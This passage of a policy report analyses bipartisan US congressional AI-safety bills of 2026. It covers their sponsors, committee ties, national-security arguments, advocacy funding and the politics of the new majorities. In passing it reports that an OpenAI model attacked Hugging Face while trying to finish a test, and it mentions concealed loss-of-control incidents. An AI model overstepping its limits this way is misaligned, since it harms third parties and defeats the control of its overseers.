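| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 3 Democrats (Trahan), 3 Republicans (Obernolte) | Energy and Commerce Committee | Misuse and loss of control | The sponsors' own June draft | In committee |
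| Senate talks (2026) | 2 Republicans (Thune, Cruz), 1 Democrat (Klobuchar) | Commerce Committee | Misuse | Earlier Thune and Klobuchar bill | Stalled without a text |
| Superintelligence ban (2026) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat); no known Republican | No partner in the other party | Loss of control | Hugging Face breach | Introduced |
| SAFE AI draft (2026) | 2 Democrats (Beyer, Jacobs), 1 Republican (Maloy) | House AI task force (Beyer and Jacobs only) | Misuse and loss of control | Summer incidents; employees' warnings | Draft |
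| MONITOR Act (2026) | 1 Democrat (Schiff); no Republican | No partner in the other party | Dangerous frontier models | Summer incidents; employees' warnings | Introduced |

The nuclear-launch bill had the most Republican supporters but never got a hearing. Bills that clear committee often don't get a floor vote either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. A partner in the other party makes a bill possible, especially in the Senate, but the majority's leaders decide whether it gets a vote.

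### Earlier joint work

The House AI task force seems a likely place for these partnerships to have started. Party leaders set it up in February 2024 with 12 members from each party. Obernolte chaired it and Ted Lieu co-chaired it. At a later hearing, transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*, Obernolte said that co-leading the task force had shown him the importance of American leadership in AI, and he called AI-enabled cyberattacks a growing threat.

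Four of the seven lead sponsors of the bipartisan House proposals of 2026 served on the task force: Lieu, Obernolte, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs. The three proposals are the AI Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI draft.

- Share of lead sponsors who served: 4 ÷ 7 = 57%.
- Share of all House seats: 24 ÷ 435 = 5.5%.

Former task force members were about ten times as common among the lead sponsors as in the House. Party leaders probably chose people for the task force who already cared about AI, so serving on it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

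But none of the three partnerships pairs a Democrat and a Republican who both served on it. Nathaniel Moran, Trahan and Maloy were not members. Obernolte and Beyer did work together in 2025 on the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers access to computing power and places no limits on AI companies. Lieu sat on the House Democratic commission that opposed Obernolte's June 2026 draft.

The task force's members learned about AI together but drew very different conclusions. Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, supported the 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined Bernie Sanders in calling for a moratorium on new data centres.

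Committee work explains more of the pairs. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal led a subcommittee together in 2023 and 2024, before they introduced their testing bill. Marsha Blackburn, who joined them in March 2026, had already written the Kids Online Safety Act with Blumenthal, which the Senate passed 91 to 3 in 2024. Lieu had served on two committees with both Ken Buck and Nathaniel Moran. Two months after their nuclear-launch bill, Lieu and Buck introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI.

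Many possible pairs on a committee of 40 or 50 people never work together, so a shared committee alone is weak evidence of how two sponsors found each other. Blackburn's history with Blumenthal is stronger evidence because they had already negotiated a difficult technology bill. Earlier joint work does not explain why Maloy joined Beyer and Jacobs.

### National security

National security arguments let Republicans support limits on AI without endorsing regulation in general. Buck wanted a human chain of command over nuclear weapons, the Romney group wanted to keep weapons from terrorists, and Ted Cruz described the Senate talks in terms of biological and nuclear threats. This approach also has the best legislative record. The 2024 nuclear policy became law through the annual defence act, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put a binding ban in its draft of the 2027 act.

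Nathaniel Moran's interest also fits this explanation. He sits on the House select committee on competition with China, which held a hearing on AI in June 2025. The transcript (House Select Committee, 2025) lists him as present, along with Zachary Nunn, who had cosponsored the nuclear-launch bill. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, opened by asking whether free nations or authoritarian regimes would lead in AI.

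Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network gave members of Congress an argument for worrying about both China and loss of control. In written testimony, Beall (2025) said he wanted the United States to beat China commercially and militarily, but argued that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing, and perhaps a treaty if each side could verify what the other was doing. A year later, his organisation endorsed Moran's kill-switch bill. Moran may have reached his position some other way, but a conservative could defend Beall's argument to voters who wanted to beat China.

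A national-security argument seems to help win Republican support only when Republicans can hear it from someone they trust. Members introduced the nuclear-launch bill with the same text in both chambers within a week. Five House Republicans supported it, but no Republican senator did. In the House, Buck was a lead sponsor and could ask other Republicans to join, while the Senate sponsors were all on the left. Kirsten Gillibrand's 2026 bill on military AI was entirely about national security, and she announced it without any cosponsors.

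Opponents of regulation also appeal to national security, arguing that new rules would let China catch up. In December, Trahan (2026) called that argument "debunked" in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, because California's frontier AI law had been in force since January and the state was still home to many of the world's top AI companies. But eleven months is a short time for a company to move its laboratories, and the law mainly requires transparency and incident reports. Her example is evidence against the claim that any rule would surrender the American lead, but it is not enough to predict the effect of mandatory approval before release.

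### Distrust of technology companies

This helped Hawley and Blumenthal's bill more than any other in the table. Hawley's main fear in 2023 was that two or three corporations would control AI and act like governments. In 2025, he and Blackburn opposed a Cruz-backed attempt to block state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). Both cited the rights of state legislatures. So the two Republicans on the testing bill had already broken with much of their party over AI.

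Obernolte had a different reason for working with a Democrat. He wants a single national standard, as many AI companies do, and that explains the FRONTIER Act much better than hostility to the industry does. He defended the idea behind the moratorium, telling Route Fifty that the federal government "needs to go first and define where the lanes are" for state rules.

Shared distrust of companies did not make it easy for Sanders to find a Republican partner. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill together, in 2025, to cap credit-card interest at 10%, but they support different remedies for AI. Hawley wants to test AI systems and let people sue over the damage they do, while Sanders wants to ban the most advanced ones and pause work on many others.

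A wide range of groups outside Congress also distrust the AI companies. Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, on the left, signed the coalition letter that ARI published in September, as did the Institute for Family Studies, which is better known among conservatives. The letter accused the companies of breaking the public's trust "time and again" and of hiding details of loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

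In early December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China, and they sounded equally angry. Huang said he had not known about it. Hashim and colleagues expected many more hearings once Democrats took control. The members' anger combined distrust of a company with fear of China, which made it easy for Republicans to join in. It may help the export-control bills that Nathaniel Moran has cosponsored, but members who are angry about smuggled chips can still oppose safety tests.

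Some Republicans distrust federal power more than AI companies. In September, Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a kill-switch bill by John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, even though it would have left the companies in control of the switch. Paul cited the risks of regulating and the need to understand the subject better, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which sides with him.

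### Alarming incidents

The parties in Congress have often agreed after a crisis. Solender gave the example of the 2021–2022 Congress, after the pandemic began and a mob attacked the Capitol. It passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, each with votes from both parties.

The AI warnings of September 2026 also helped bring some members of the two parties together. Within a week, Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus also planned to work on a federal framework.

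But most of the partnerships were older than the incidents:

- **September 2023:** Hawley and Blumenthal publish their framework.
- **March 2026:** Blackburn joins their testing bill.
- **4 June:** Obernolte and Trahan publish their draft.
- **12 June:** Anthropic receives the directive that takes two models offline.
- **13 July:** Lieu's office dates the text of the Kill Switch Act.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face.

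The directive could have brought Lieu and Nathaniel Moran together. Moran was already working on the problem by the end of June, when he introduced his bill on reporting AI incidents, so the breach could not have been what united them. In August, Lieu based much of his case for the Kill Switch Act on the breach, and emphasised that OpenAI's model had acted without malice and was only trying to finish its test. He described the partnership as one between a conservative Texan and a progressive Californian, which gives voters a good reason to support the bill, but he did not say how the two men came to write it.

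Incidents may better explain Maloy's decision. Beyer and Jacobs floated their plan at an AI conference that autumn, and she was a sponsor by 19 November. Otherwise, the events of 2026 mostly gave existing partners, such as Hawley and Blumenthal, a reason to press harder. The events did not lead to a vote, partly because the president and the House Speaker still opposed new rules.

### Advocacy groups and their donors

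Advocacy groups help sponsors by briefing members, commenting on drafts, commissioning polls and endorsing the finished bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) prepared its endorsement of the Kill Switch Act before the sponsors had introduced it. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* said they were "slated" to do so that Thursday. ControlAI also backed the bill. It developed its approach in Britain, where it briefed legislators individually and had won more than 100 of them over to its campaign by the end of 2025.

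Some groups can reassure Republicans that a bill is not a Democratic project. Brendan Steinhauser, a longtime conservative strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI. After the election, he urged both parties to "reach across the aisle" and named the two bills Nathaniel Moran had worked on (Giella 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). He also cited his group's poll, in which 81% of voters wanted candidates who supported AI safety. Almost any candidate could claim to fit that description, so the figure is weak evidence of support for a particular bill.

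On 17 July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to increase support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The group's founders are Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Anthropic had given the group $20 million in February.

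Critics say this kind of money creates a false appearance of agreement. If a few donors pay for the experts, the polls and the campaign advertising, a Democrat and a Republican who seem to have reached the same view independently may have been listening to the same people. POLITICO reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through another organisation. Two years later, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors.

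Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that the company had supported exemptions for smaller developers, which would make little sense if it wanted to shut them out. Nathaniel Moran has rejected a milder suggestion from lobbyists, that he is nudging his party towards AI safety. He said lawmakers decide their policies for themselves (Irwin, 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*).

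The strongest evidence against the charge that a donor bought these partnerships is that the bills go further than Anthropic seems to have wanted. Anthropic reportedly objected to a central power in the Senate negotiators' bill, and its own proposal was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The timing of the $15 million project also counts against the charge, because it began after Hawley, Blumenthal, Obernolte and Trahan had found their partners, and only six days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill.

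The concern about fellows and briefings is harder to dismiss because few members know much about AI, so outside experts can influence which dangers they notice and which remedies they consider. Opponents of regulation have money too. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Public lists of donors and the staff they pay for would let voters judge the influence of both sides.

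### What a partner costs

Irwin reported that most Republicans are reluctant to discuss the risks of an industry so close to Trump. Nathaniel Moran, whom Irwin called arguably the most active House Republican on AI safety, has some protection because Trump endorsed him, but even he does not sign on to every proposal. In October he was "in the process of looking at" Beyer and Jacobs' plan, which borrowed from both of his bills. Beyer and Jacobs released the outline a month later with Maloy as its Republican sponsor.

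Working with the other party can hurt Democrats politically too. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between members who wanted to compromise and members who wanted sweeping rules. Trahan's experience shows why it is hard to satisfy both groups. Her original FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws, which helped attract Obernolte but made the bill unacceptable to many Democrats. Her revision would protect stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

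Because so few Republicans are involved, one departure can end a project. Three of the five House Republicans on the nuclear-launch bill, including Buck, had left by the time the next Congress met. When Mitt Romney retired, the bill he led lost its main Republican advocate. Maggie Hassan later worked with another Republican, Jim Banks, but on a research program that would place no duties on companies.

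When a member leaves Congress, their staff often leave too and take their knowledge with them. Knowledge of AI is already scarce among staff. Irwin found no House member with a personal aide who worked only on AI until Nathaniel Moran decided to hire one for the next Congress. Moran needs the help because he isn't on the committees that handle most AI bills. The China committee has technology specialists but cannot amend a bill or send it to the floor.

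### The new majorities

Until now, a House Democrat with an AI bill has needed a Republican to help get a hearing. When Democrats take control of the hearings in January 2027, Republicans will need Democratic partners instead. The majority party also hires most committee staff, so Republicans will lose much of their expert help.

House Democrats elected Lieu as caucus chair by acclamation on 18 November, which makes him their fourth-ranking leader. He can now meet privately with the people who decide the schedule and argue for a vote on the Kill Switch Act. But a caucus chair's main job is to keep Democrats united and help them win elections, so a Texas Republican may find it awkward to sponsor a bill with someone who is trying to defeat his colleagues.

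Trahan has already raised her demands. In her December article, she wrote that the original FRONTIER Act "once felt like the best we could hope for" under Republican control. She now calls such requirements "table stakes", the minimum for a serious bill. Her update would put independent evaluators inside the largest companies, require developers to report near misses, let the government order them to fix specific faults or pause a model, and address recursive self-improvement.

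She based her case on the election. Voters in 10 states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres, and they chose limits in all but one. Votes are stronger evidence than answers to an advocacy group's poll, but people can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity bills. The results are better evidence that voters distrust the AI industry than that they fear losing control of its products.

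Nathaniel Moran wrote in the same series of articles that his fellow Republicans, if they want to win in 2028, should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast, according to Hashim and colleagues. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, had reached a similar conclusion two days after the midterms. He wanted the party to put Trump's AI accord into law (Spicer, 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). That would let Republicans vote for binding rules as a way of completing the president's work.

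The administration has since made this easier. Its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues reported. A Democrat who wants mandatory audits could now offer Republicans a bill that makes Trump's own requirement permanent, but it would be much harder to win their support for developer liability.

Democrats could pass a bill in the House without any Republicans, but not turn it into law that way. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, Giella reported. To override a veto with every House member voting, supporters need 290 votes. If Democrats held 235 seats, for example, they would need at least 55 Republicans:

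290 − 235 = 55

No bill in the table has had more than five. A sponsor who expects a veto may therefore prefer a strong bill that unites Democrats and gives them something to campaign on in 2028, while one who thinks Trump would sign a narrow bill has to keep Republican support and probably accept weaker rules. Trahan wrote that Congress should act before 2028, but in her revision she is moving away from the Republican who could help her do that.

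### Proposals for an AI committee

Several Democrats want a new committee where members of both parties could work on AI together. Lieu privately proposed a House select committee to Democratic leaders before the election, Solender reported. John Hickenlooper has suggested one for the Senate, and Chris Van Hollen wants a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also supports a joint committee. Its *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argued that automated AI research could threaten the world and that Congress has little time to respond.

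Bills on closely related dangers now go to different committees. House leaders sent the nuclear-launch bill to Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, the Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act to Energy and Commerce and to Science. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran are not on Homeland Security, so they cannot press for the Kill Switch Act from inside the committee. Hawley and Blumenthal had the same problem in the Senate. A single committee could hire specialists, compare the bills, and notice conflicts, such as the one between the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act over who may order a shutdown.

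The House can create a select committee by majority vote, without the Senate or the president. A joint committee would need the agreement of both chambers, and a minority of senators could delay it. It is less clear whether existing chairs would give up any power. If they refuse, the new body may resemble the China committee, which can investigate and recommend but cannot advance a bill. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, has her own plan for catastrophic AI risks and little reason to hand the subject to someone else.

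Even a committee without the power to write bills could ease the shortage of partners if its Republican members stayed for several years and had their own expert staff. The 2024 task force published its report that December and ended with that Congress. Its members later wrote many of the House bills, but they had to find partners in the other party elsewhere.
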